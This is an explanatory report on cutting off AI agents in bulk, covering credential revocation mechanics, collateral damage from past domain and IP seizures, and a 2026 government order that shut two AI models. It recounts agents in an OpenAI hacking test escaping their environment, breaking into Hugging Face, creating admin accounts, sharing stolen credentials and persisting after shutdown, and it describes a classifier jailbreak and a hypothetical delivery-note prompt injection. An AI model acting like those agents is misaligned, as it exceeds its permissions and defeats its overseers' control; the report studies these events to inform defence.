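# Mass revocation of AI agents: collateral damage, false positives and abuse

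## How AI agents are cut off in bulk, and why speed is wanted

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation, its operator. For example, a small bookshop's agent might read the day's orders every afternoon, compare couriers' prices, book the collections and email each customer a tracking number. To do this it needs credentials, which are tokens, keys, certificates or accounts that let it prove who it is or what it may do. This agent has a key for the AI model it runs on, an identity in a login system and an account with a courier, and somebody other than the bookshop can withdraw each of them.

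Mass revocation is a single decision that cuts off many agents, usually because they share an attribute such as the model they run on, the vendor who built them or the network address they use. It appeals to anyone who has to stop agents that work faster than people can follow, but it also stops agents whose operators did nothing wrong.

### Where an agent can be stopped

The model provider is the company that runs the AI model behind the agent. If it blocks the bookshop's key, the agent's next request to the model fails and the work stops partway, perhaps with the collections booked but the customers not yet told. But the courier account stays open, and the login tokens still work for anyone who has a copy. The bookshop could also connect the same software to another provider's model and continue. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines,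 there may be no provider to switch it off.

An identity provider checks logins for an organisation and issues access tokens, short-lived passes that other services accept. Okta and Microsoft Entra offer this for agents as well as employees. Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking with the identity provider again. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* explains that a deactivated application gets no new tokens, but the ones it already holds remain valid until they expire. In Microsoft 365, access tokens last one hour by default and cannot be revoked, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An agent with a fresh token could therefore keep working for most of an hour after an administrator deactivated its application.

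Microsoft has a partial remedy called continuous access evaluation, in which the identity provider notifies the service that accepts the tokens, so that the service can refuse them before they expire. Microsoft aims for near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers software identities only when they make requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's own cloud services, so it does not cover a courier's booking site. The application's developer also has to opt in.

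Okta's position is similar in practice. When it announced its products for agents, Okta promised a kill switch that can "instantly revoke all access tokens", but its support pages describe a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorization server, and existing tokens keep working until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. The two accounts are just about compatible, since revocation may well be instant once somebody orders it. But nothing triggers the switch automatically, so somebody has to notice the problem first.

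Blocking an agent also depends on whose authority it is using. Delegation is the passing of authority from a person or agent to another agent. If the bookseller delegates by letting the agent act in her name, the tokens belong to her login, and a block aimed at agents can miss them. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists as a gap that access policies targeting agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft has a separate policy for that case, but an administrator has to know about it and switch it on.

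The platform the agent uses, here the courier, can close the agent's account. If the courier checks the account at every request, bookings with it stop at once. Everything else keeps running, and an agent that can't book with one courier may try another, as the bookseller would normally want.

A government can order any of these companies to act. The order has no technical effect until the company complies, and it covers only what that company controls. Even so, an order in June 2026 shut down two AI models for all their users. Some proposals would build the off switch into the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 think-tank plan for AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. According to Axios, powerful AI systems currently run across many computers and have no single off switch.

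### Suspension, revocation and the size of the cut

A suspension is a cutoff that can be lifted without issuing a new credential, while a revocation is permanent and the operator needs a new credential afterwards. Vendors use these words loosely, so checking what each switch does is safer than relying on its name.

Microsoft Entra can disable agents at several scales. The larger shutdowns depend on a blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template for creating agents of the same type. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, the individual agents have no credentials of their own. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all of them, so disabling it stops every agent created from it.

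| Action in Microsoft Entra | Who stops | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable one agent identity | That agent | An owner or administrator re-enables it |
| Disable a blueprint | Every agent that came from it | An administrator re-enables the blueprint |
| Block all agent identities by policy | Every agent in the organisation that logs in as itself | An administrator lifts the policy |
| Delete a blueprint | Every agent that came from it | Restoration within 30 days, then none |

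The first three actions are suspensions. Deletion becomes a full revocation after 30 days, when Microsoft says it is final. The first action is a single cutoff, and the others are mass cutoffs that an administrator can carry out from the same set of menus. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the policy block as a "temporary, reversible, tenant-wide hold" (a tenant is one organisation's account) and warns that agents already running may begin to fail.

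Cutting off agents can also affect more than one organisation. Suppose the bookshop bought its agent from a software vendor that supplies 300 shops from one blueprint. EntraDiff records a warning that disabling a blueprint globally can make related agents fail in other tenants, in this case the shops. Other products offer a similar range of options. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

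Switching an agent off tends to be easier than switching it back on. EntraDiff notes that an agent's sponsor, a person assigned to answer for it, can disable the agent but cannot re-enable it. Lifting a suspension also restores only the agent's credential and doesn't undo the effects of the downtime. If the bookshop's agent is down from Friday evening to Monday morning, any parcels delayed over the weekend will still be late.

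### The July 2026 incident

The case for fast, wide cutoffs is that agents could do serious damage before anyone works out what is happening. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had disabled some of their usual safeguards for the test. Agents running on an unreleased research model, and to a lesser extent on GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them to.

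Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, treats the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

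Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. They averaged about 160 actions an hour over roughly four and a half days. The Decoder gives two and a half days, probably because it counts only the time inside Hugging Face's own systems, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July. Once inside, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker machine to having administrator access across several clusters. Most of this happened over a weekend, and a security team that started work on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent it.

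Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and that the company had rebuilt the affected machines and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and it linked the alert to the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its side by then.

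The platform's cutoff protected only the platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that from 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it did not know that it needed to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same type of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the open internet the next day. OpenAI had a working alarm and had already carried out a revocation, but nobody in charge understood how serious the activity was. This is an argument for stopping agents by default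 while people investigate.

OpenAI also wants to stop agents in groups because so many were involved. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents shared stolen credentials with one another, so closing one account or ending one run would have changed little. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves. By 23 July OpenAI reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, but then found one more version running on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt tests by type of workload, type of agent or task, and it expects its teams to pause any activity that they cannot clear as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

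OpenAI's experience may carry over only partly to the bookshop. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which, if right, is a strong argument for speed. But it made that judgement in hindsight, about agents that ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. More importantly, OpenAI was stopping its own experiments, so it bore the delayed training runs and slower research itself. When a provider cuts off thousands of other people's agents, those people bear most of the harm, and the provider has less reason to be careful.

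### Five routes to harm

Most simply, a cutoff that is too broad can harm the bookshop. Suppose a fraudster uses one of the 300 agents that share the vendor's blueprint. The vendor disables the blueprint, cutting off the bookshop too, although nobody suspected it. The bookshop's loss is collateral damage, meaning harm to agents or people who were caught by a cutoff but were not its target.

A false positive is a harmless agent that somebody judges harmful and cuts off. The bookshop becomes the target if, for example, a long-awaited novel comes out, its agent books 400 collections instead of the usual 20, and the courier's fraud monitor flags the account. Hugging Face met a mild version of this problem during its emergency. Its responders had to feed real attack commands to AI models to analyse them, and the commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell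 a defender from an attacker. This fell short of a cutoff, since the filters refused requests but left the credentials alone. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, but few bookshops have a spare model ready.

The agent can also fail while all its own credentials are valid. If it sends every address to a separate checking service before it books, it can fail when someone revokes that service's credential, perhaps for good reason. The bookshop's agent is then a dependent, meaning an agent, service or person that stops working when someone else's credential is revoked. The bookseller may not know that the service exists, and whoever revoked its credential may never have heard of her.

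A provoked revocation is a cutoff that an attacker causes in order to harm the party cut off. For example, a rival shop might place an order with a bookseller and hide instructions in the delivery note that make her AI agent book and cancel hundreds of courier collections. The courier then closes her account. This is harder to put right than a false alarm because the agent really was misbehaving. The bookseller has to show that somebody else caused the misbehaviour, although the logs show her own agent making the bookings and cancellations.

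Last, an authority can use the cutoff against an opponent. Suppose the bookshop sells a book that embarrasses a minister, and an official presses the courier or the model provider to drop the shop as a customer. Even a narrow cutoff that spares every dependent does harm here, because the bookshop was the intended target. To hide the motive, the official can point to a security alert, real or provoked, and the case may then look from outside like one of the other four.

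## Blocks that hit everyone who shares an address: the No-IP seizure and later cases

The bookshop in the earlier example lost its agent because of one fraudster among 300 shops. Something similar has happened on the ordinary internet for years, whenever a company or a court blocks an address that many people share. In several of these older cases, somebody counted the bystanders who were affected.

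### Why one address can stand for thousands of people

Every computer on the internet communicates through a numeric IP address. IPv4, the older and still very common kind, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the supply of unused ones ran out in the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. Similarly, hosting companies can put thousands of websites at one address, and a visitor's browser specifies which site to load when it connects.

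Somebody who blocks an address can't distinguish between the users or sites that share it. An online shop that refuses connections from an address blocks everyone who uses that address, and an internet provider that blocks a server's address cuts its customers off from every site hosted there.

Sharing an IP address is now normal. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* (Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues) found that in February 2025 only 0.2% of domains ending in .com, .net or .org had an IPv4 address to themselves. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served nearly 10 million domains. Among visitors' addresses, 5% sent 55% of the requests in a sample from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

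Some addresses are still fairly safe to block. According to *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020), almost half of the addresses on a set of security blocklists hosted a single domain. This is compatible with the figures from Habib and colleagues because domains are spread so unevenly across addresses. In their study, 50 addresses serve 55% of the domains, while 16% of the addresses serve just one. A block may therefore affect nobody else or several million others, and there is no way to tell which from the address alone.

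### Microsoft and No-IP, 2014

No-IP, a service of the US company Vitalwerks, provides dynamic DNS. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric internet addresses. A home connection's address can change at any time, so a name that pointed to it may stop working. A No-IP customer picks a hostname, such as example.no-ip.org, under one of the company's domains, and No-IP keeps it pointed at the customer's current address. In 2014 the service had about 18 million users.

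Criminals liked the service for the same reason. Two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, relied on No-IP hostnames to connect infected computers to whoever controlled them. Boscovich (2014), a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* that Microsoft had detected the two families more than 7.4 million times in a year. When these infections used dynamic DNS, he added, they used No-IP 93% of the time.

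On 19 June Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for a temporary order without telling No-IP, and the judge granted it on 26 June after hearing only Microsoft's side. No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that the company first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when somebody knocked on its chief executive's door with a copy of the order.

The order covered 23 domains, essentially all of those behind the free service. (Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains* and iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure* both first gave 22, then updated the figure to 23.) It required the registries, which keep the master records for endings such as .org, to list Microsoft's servers as the authority for these domains, so lookups of No-IP hostnames now went to Microsoft. Microsoft planned to direct lookups for the listed malware hostnames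 to a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic from infected machines that would otherwise reach the criminals, and to answer all other lookups correctly.

Microsoft meant to block only some 18,000 hostnames, but to filter them out it had to answer lookups for every hostname on the seized domains, which No-IP put at billions a day. It failed to do so. Nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million websites and devices became unreachable. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) blames misconfigured servers, while an earlier company statement to the press blamed a lack of capacity. Microsoft has admitted to a "technical error" but has not explained it further.

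On Tuesday 1 July, Microsoft announced that it had restored all service by 6 a.m. Pacific time, but Dark Reading reported that No-IP was still receiving complaints later that day. On 2 July, Microsoft agreed to return the domains before any court ordered it to. No-IP got 22 of them back that day and the last one on 3 July, and expected all users to be online within another 24 hours. By this timeline, the worst-affected users would have been offline for about four days, although *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported nearly a week.

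Users described how the seizure affected them in comments under No-IP's announcement. One relied on internet cameras to check on an infirm mother who lived alone. Another ran a small company whose customers couldn't reach its phone system for days. No-IP had suggested that users move to new hostnames on its five remaining domains. This worked for some, but one customer with many remote machines had to update each one and the computers that connected to them.

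The two companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks "was not knowingly involved" with the malware, and both companies agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently. In its statement, Microsoft regretted any inconvenience to No-IP's customers but did not mention any payment to them.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft argued that No-IP had done too little about abuse despite numerous reports from security researchers. It kept the lawsuit secret because the criminals would have moved to another dynamic DNS provider if warned. EFF, a US digital-rights group, replied that this justified hiding the lawsuit from the criminals but not from No-IP. EFF's writer was a No-IP user who also lost service. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and police. No-IP maintains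 that one email to its abuse team would have been enough. If so, the secrecy gained little and prevented Microsoft from asking the one party that could have told it how many lookups to expect.

The seizure did hurt attackers, and more of them than Microsoft had named. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reported that at least 25% of the advanced hacking groups Kaspersky was tracking had been "affected in some form". This is good evidence because Kaspersky had no stake in the lawsuit, but the measure is loose. Kaspersky also expected these groups to switch to hacked websites and direct IP addresses, so the benefit may not have lasted.

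It's also unclear how much of the benefit depended on the outage. Kaspersky saw some of the attackers' hostnames pointing to what looked like Microsoft's sinkhole, so the filter was working for those. A filter that also let harmless traffic through would have stopped them just as well. Kaspersky also lost two hostnames that it had taken over from attackers and was using to find and warn victims. In *Gone fubar*, written for business customers, Kaspersky welcomed the blow to criminals but thought the collateral damage was too high.

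### About 280 bystanders per target

EFF's figures allow a rough measure of the damage. It counts just over 18,000 botnet machines "at as many subdomains", and nearly 5 million subdomains that failed although Microsoft had no complaint about them. A subdomain here is the same thing as a hostname, so the units match:

5,000,000 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 278

That is roughly 280 bystanders for each target. EFF also calls the order 99.6% overbroad, which fits, since 18,000 is about 0.4% of 5 million. But it then puts the botnets' share of No-IP's subdomains at 0.1%, which contradicts those figures. My best guess is that EFF divided by users instead of hostnames, since 18,000 is 0.1% of No-IP's 18 million users.

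Other sources give different counts, all of them in hostnames.

| Source | Targets | Bystanders | Bystanders per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EFF | 18,000 | nearly 5 million | about 280 |
| No-IP | 22,000 | nearly 5 million | about 230 |
| Krebs on Security | 18,400 | 4 million | about 220 |
| No-IP's manager, in the same article | 2,000 still active | 4 million | about 2,000 |

The last row is unfair to Microsoft because it excludes idle hostnames from the targets but counts them among the bystanders. Many hostnames must have been idle or duplicates if 5 million of them led to only 1.8 million websites and devices. Dividing 1.8 million by 2,000 gives about 900, but this is only a rough guess, since it compares machines to hostnames.

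A more serious problem is that a malicious hostname may represent many more people than a legitimate one. EFF treats each malicious hostname as one infected machine. Krebs on Security says infected PCs used these hostnames to find the attackers' servers, in which case hundreds of PCs could depend on one hostname. Microsoft's 7.4 million detections aren't a count of victims, but they suggest far more than 18,000 infected computers. The seizure may therefore have cut off fewer than 280 people for each person it could have protected.

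Malicious use of dynamic DNS appears more common when measured by traffic than by domains. Lemos cites an estimate by the security firm OpenDNS that 4% of dynamic DNS domains are malicious, or 24 harmless ones for each bad one, and a Cisco finding that 20% of dynamic DNS requests were malicious, or four harmless requests for each bad one. Both figures cover all kinds of malware at all providers, so they don't contradict the 280. They help explain why a security team that watches traffic might think criminals used No-IP heavily, even though the company had millions of ordinary customers.

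### mooo.com and Piracy Shield

In February 2011, before the No-IP case, US authorities seized ten domains in an operation against child pornography. One was mooo.com, which a free dynamic DNS service shared among its users, so the seizure took down about 84,000 hostnames. Even if a hundred of these had been real targets, it would have hit about 840 bystanders for each one. Visitors to personal and small business sites found a government banner about child pornography, which made the owners look like criminals, whereas No-IP's customers only seemed to be offline. The service recovered the domain within days, and the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged the mistake.

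Italy has made fast blocking routine. Since February 2024, its Piracy Shield system has let copyright holders report IP addresses and domain names that carry illegal streams, at first mainly of football. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, and neither they nor the regulator, AGCOM, checks the report beforehand. Within the first month, somebody reported a Cloudflare address, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, somebody reported a web address that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and Italians lost both for several hours.

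AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks. For *90th Minute* (2025), Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy, which they checked against official and commercial lookup tools. They then searched DNS records for other names that depended on the blocked resources, and opened the websites that still responded, to see what they were.

In June 2025 the researchers found 7,114 affected names that nobody had reported. Only 1,931 of these answered with a web page. The researchers judged that 617 of those were related to streaming and 510 were not, and they couldn't classify the other 804. The 510 included company sites, hotels and restaurants, and 19 Albanian websites at a single address. This is a minimum, because the researchers couldn't see every name on the internet and didn't measure damage to email or apps.

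The list held 10,918 IP addresses, so there was about one confirmed bystander website for every 21 blocked addresses. That average is low compared with the No-IP case, but the harm was concentrated in 131 addresses, about 1% of the list, which accounted for 508 of the 510 websites. Blocking the Cloudflare address, which is no longer in that count, had cut off nearly 80 times as many sites. A blocker could go for months without hurting many people and then cut off 40,000 websites with an order that looks like all the others.

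Blocking by name did much less damage, accounting for only 2 of the 510 websites in this count. About 4% of the blocked names in the study, or some 1,700, were under No-IP's domain ddns.net. Italy blocked these individual hostnames and left the rest of the domain alone, which is what Microsoft had meant to do. Blocking a single name can still affect millions of people if they all use it, as the Google Drive incident shows.

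A block can also affect people who start using the address later. Prado explains in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that Piracy Shield's blocks last almost indefinitely, while hosting companies keep passing old addresses on to new customers. The researchers found 453 addresses that were leased only after Italy had blocked them, and 451 were still blocked. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that was already on the list. It noticed a problem when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a replacement but never learned the cause.

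The streamers had less trouble, since 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked names with a usable history later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. People who know they are targets expect to move, but a restaurant owner may not know that the site's address is blocked. Affected domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average. AGCOM nonetheless calls the system very effective because it blocks so many addresses and domains, according to a speaker at a June 2026 session of SSAC (2026), the security committee of the body that coordinates domain names. The number of blocks is little evidence of how many people stopped watching illegal streams.

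### When the visitors share the address

In all these cases the block made websites or devices unreachable. Websites can also block visitors. Carrier-grade NAT puts many of an internet provider's customers behind one address. The customers don't choose it and usually don't know about it.

Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained a classifier to recognise carrier-grade NAT addresses in Cloudflare's traffic. On average, Cloudflare's systems labelled 7% of the requests from such an address as coming from bots, against 13.1% for other addresses. The medians were almost equal. Yet websites using Cloudflare limited the rate of requests from the shared addresses three times as often. This is probably because requests from everyone who shares an address are counted together, so a limit that is generous for one household is very tight for a thousand, even if none of them does anything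 wrong.

Rate limiting slows people down or refuses some of their requests, so it's milder than losing a hostname for four days. It also affects some regions more than others. Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest address sharing in Africa and parts of Asia, and suspected the cause was the small number of IPv4 addresses these regions had received. Habib and colleagues, including Fayed, later tested this and found hardly any correlation between a country's addresses per person and how concentrated its traffic was. They attributed the differences to the choices of individual internet providers. Customers can do little about either a shortage of addresses or their provider's choices.

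In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) traced over 40% of the traffic on a large network to less than 2% of active addresses, and found that the share of such traffic rose between January 2024 and October 2025.

### What AI agents share

The closest equivalent for AI agents is the hosting provider, whose customers may share an IP address. Suppose the bookshop's vendor runs the agents of all 300 shops in one cloud, behind one IP address. If one agent attacks the courier's website and the courier blocks the address, 299 innocent shops lose access, which is close to the ratio in the No-IP case. The shops might lose access even without an attack. If each agent books 20 collections a day, the courier receives 6,000 bookings from one address, and its rate limit may count them as one customer's.

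Agents could also make shared addresses harder to recognise. Hsu and colleagues identify these addresses by the smooth daily rise and fall in activity as many people wake, work and go to bed. Agents that work through the night would flatten this curve, and many agents sharing an address might look like one busy machine. Cloudflare's comparison would not help either, because it treats automated requests as suspicious.

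A shared service account works more like a No-IP domain. If the vendor books for all 300 shops through one account, the courier can block one shop only by closing the account for all of them. The vendor knows which shop placed which order, as No-IP knew which customer had which hostname, so the courier could avoid cutting off the other 299 by calling the vendor first.

A mass cutoff is harder to carry out through an agent framework, the software kit developers use to build agents, because operators run their own copies, often with no switch that reaches all of them. A website may still recognise a framework by how it makes requests and refuse everything that looks like it. A capable attacker would probably disguise the agent or change frameworks, much as the streamers changed addresses, while honest users would remain blocked.

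The comparison is weakest for agents that share a model version. The provider can withdraw the version for everybody, but each customer normally has a separate key, so it can instead block the fraudster's key and leave the bookshop's alone. When Microsoft took over the No-IP domains, it had to build a filter for millions of strangers before it could spare any of them.

A provider might also be right to revoke the other 299 shops' agents. Malware on one No-IP hostname was no evidence against the camera on another, but agents that run on the same model may share its flaws. If a hidden sentence in a delivery note can trick one agent into paying a stranger, it can probably trick the others. The other shops would then be in danger too, and counting them all as bystanders would exaggerate the collateral damage. This applies only if the fault lies in something the agents share. If a fraudster gave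 dishonest instructions to an agent that works as intended, that is no reason to suspect the bookshop's agent.

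## The June 2026 order that shut two AI models for all users

A model provider can block individual customers' keys, but only if it knows which keys belong to the people it has to stop. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From release to shutdown in under four days

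Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

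Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios, but Anthropic left them up.

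At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement, but Anthropic risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

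In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a lawyer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff. It applied to people inside the country under the "deemed exports" rule. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that this rule treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled item as exporting it to that person's home country. To keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign user.

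Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). That was a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

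### How a narrow rule came to cover everyone

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to all foreign persons, and Anthropic then extended the cutoff to all users.

The second step was hard to avoid in the time available. An account may show a user's billing address and network address, but neither proves citizenship. These records can make an American on holiday in Rome look Italian and the French student in Boston look American.

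Business customers are even harder to check, because one company's key may serve staff of several nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls can also cover foreigners who reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents. For example, the bookshop's agent might run overnight with nobody logged in. The bookseller may be American and the vendor's developers Canadian, but the agent's requests to the model don't identify any of them.

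Anthropic also risked prosecution if it let a foreigner through, but only complaints and lost sales if it cut off an American. A company in that position will probably cut off anyone it is unsure about, and Anthropic was unsure about nearly everyone.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, made the fullest public case for the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when the company refused. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios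 that a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the episode.

Officials may have had a second reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, which the group might have been able to copy by training another model on its answers. Anthropic replied that the government had not raised this in talks about the jailbreak, and that Anthropic blocks access from inside China.

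Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. It described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In its later tests, the less capable Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

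These positions are partly compatible. Mythos may well be the most dangerous model, as an official told Axios, even if this jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The main disagreement is over how likely a major bypass is once someone has found a minor one. If the safeguards failed once in three days, officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a major bypass within a month.

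Anthropic answers that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets only into this margin is weak evidence that anyone can get beyond it. Anthropic expects people to find some harmful jailbreaks, but it knew of none that gave general access to Fable 5's dangerous abilities.

The Commerce Department has its own experts on this question at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau issued the order, told members of Congress that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global reports. When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it's hard to see why the jailbreak was an emergency,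 although Anthropic is not a neutral source. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the jailbreak. The suspicion about China is harder to judge because it comes from anonymous sources.

Even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a poor way to decide who lost access. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and most foreign users had no interest in hacking. The order singled out foreigners because export law controls what reaches them.

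### How access came back

The government relaxed the order in stages.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US institutions, with other partners to follow |

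On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, but was still working with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

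By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and those go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power. It's unclear how far these promises were conditions of the models' return. In his first letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate.

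### Who lost what

The shutdown immediately affected products built on Fable 5. GitHub (2026) had added the model to its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day of release. On 12 June, GitHub suspended it in every version of Copilot, including one that works as an agent in the cloud. Customers could still choose other Claude models.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint, which says the company lost the "latest tool" at the centre of its development. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". This is probably overstated, since Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four days and still had Opus 4.8, and a company that wants a court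 to freeze an order has to argue that the harm is irreparable.

The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order, which was meant to improve security, therefore interrupted an ally's safety testing. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Their loss of access may be a more serious harm than Legion's, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in the weeks before a defender finds it.

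*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) reports that Cosmic avoided downtime by automatically moving every agent that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Cosmic sells software for managing website content, with agents that write and update it. Spiro is advertising Cosmic's product, but the account is plausible, since Anthropic told users in its error message to switch to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, customers had to change the setting for each agent to move it back.

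Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is how many had access, and far fewer could have come to depend on it in under four days. Withdrawing a model that businesses had built on for a year would do much more damage, especially if no similar model were available.

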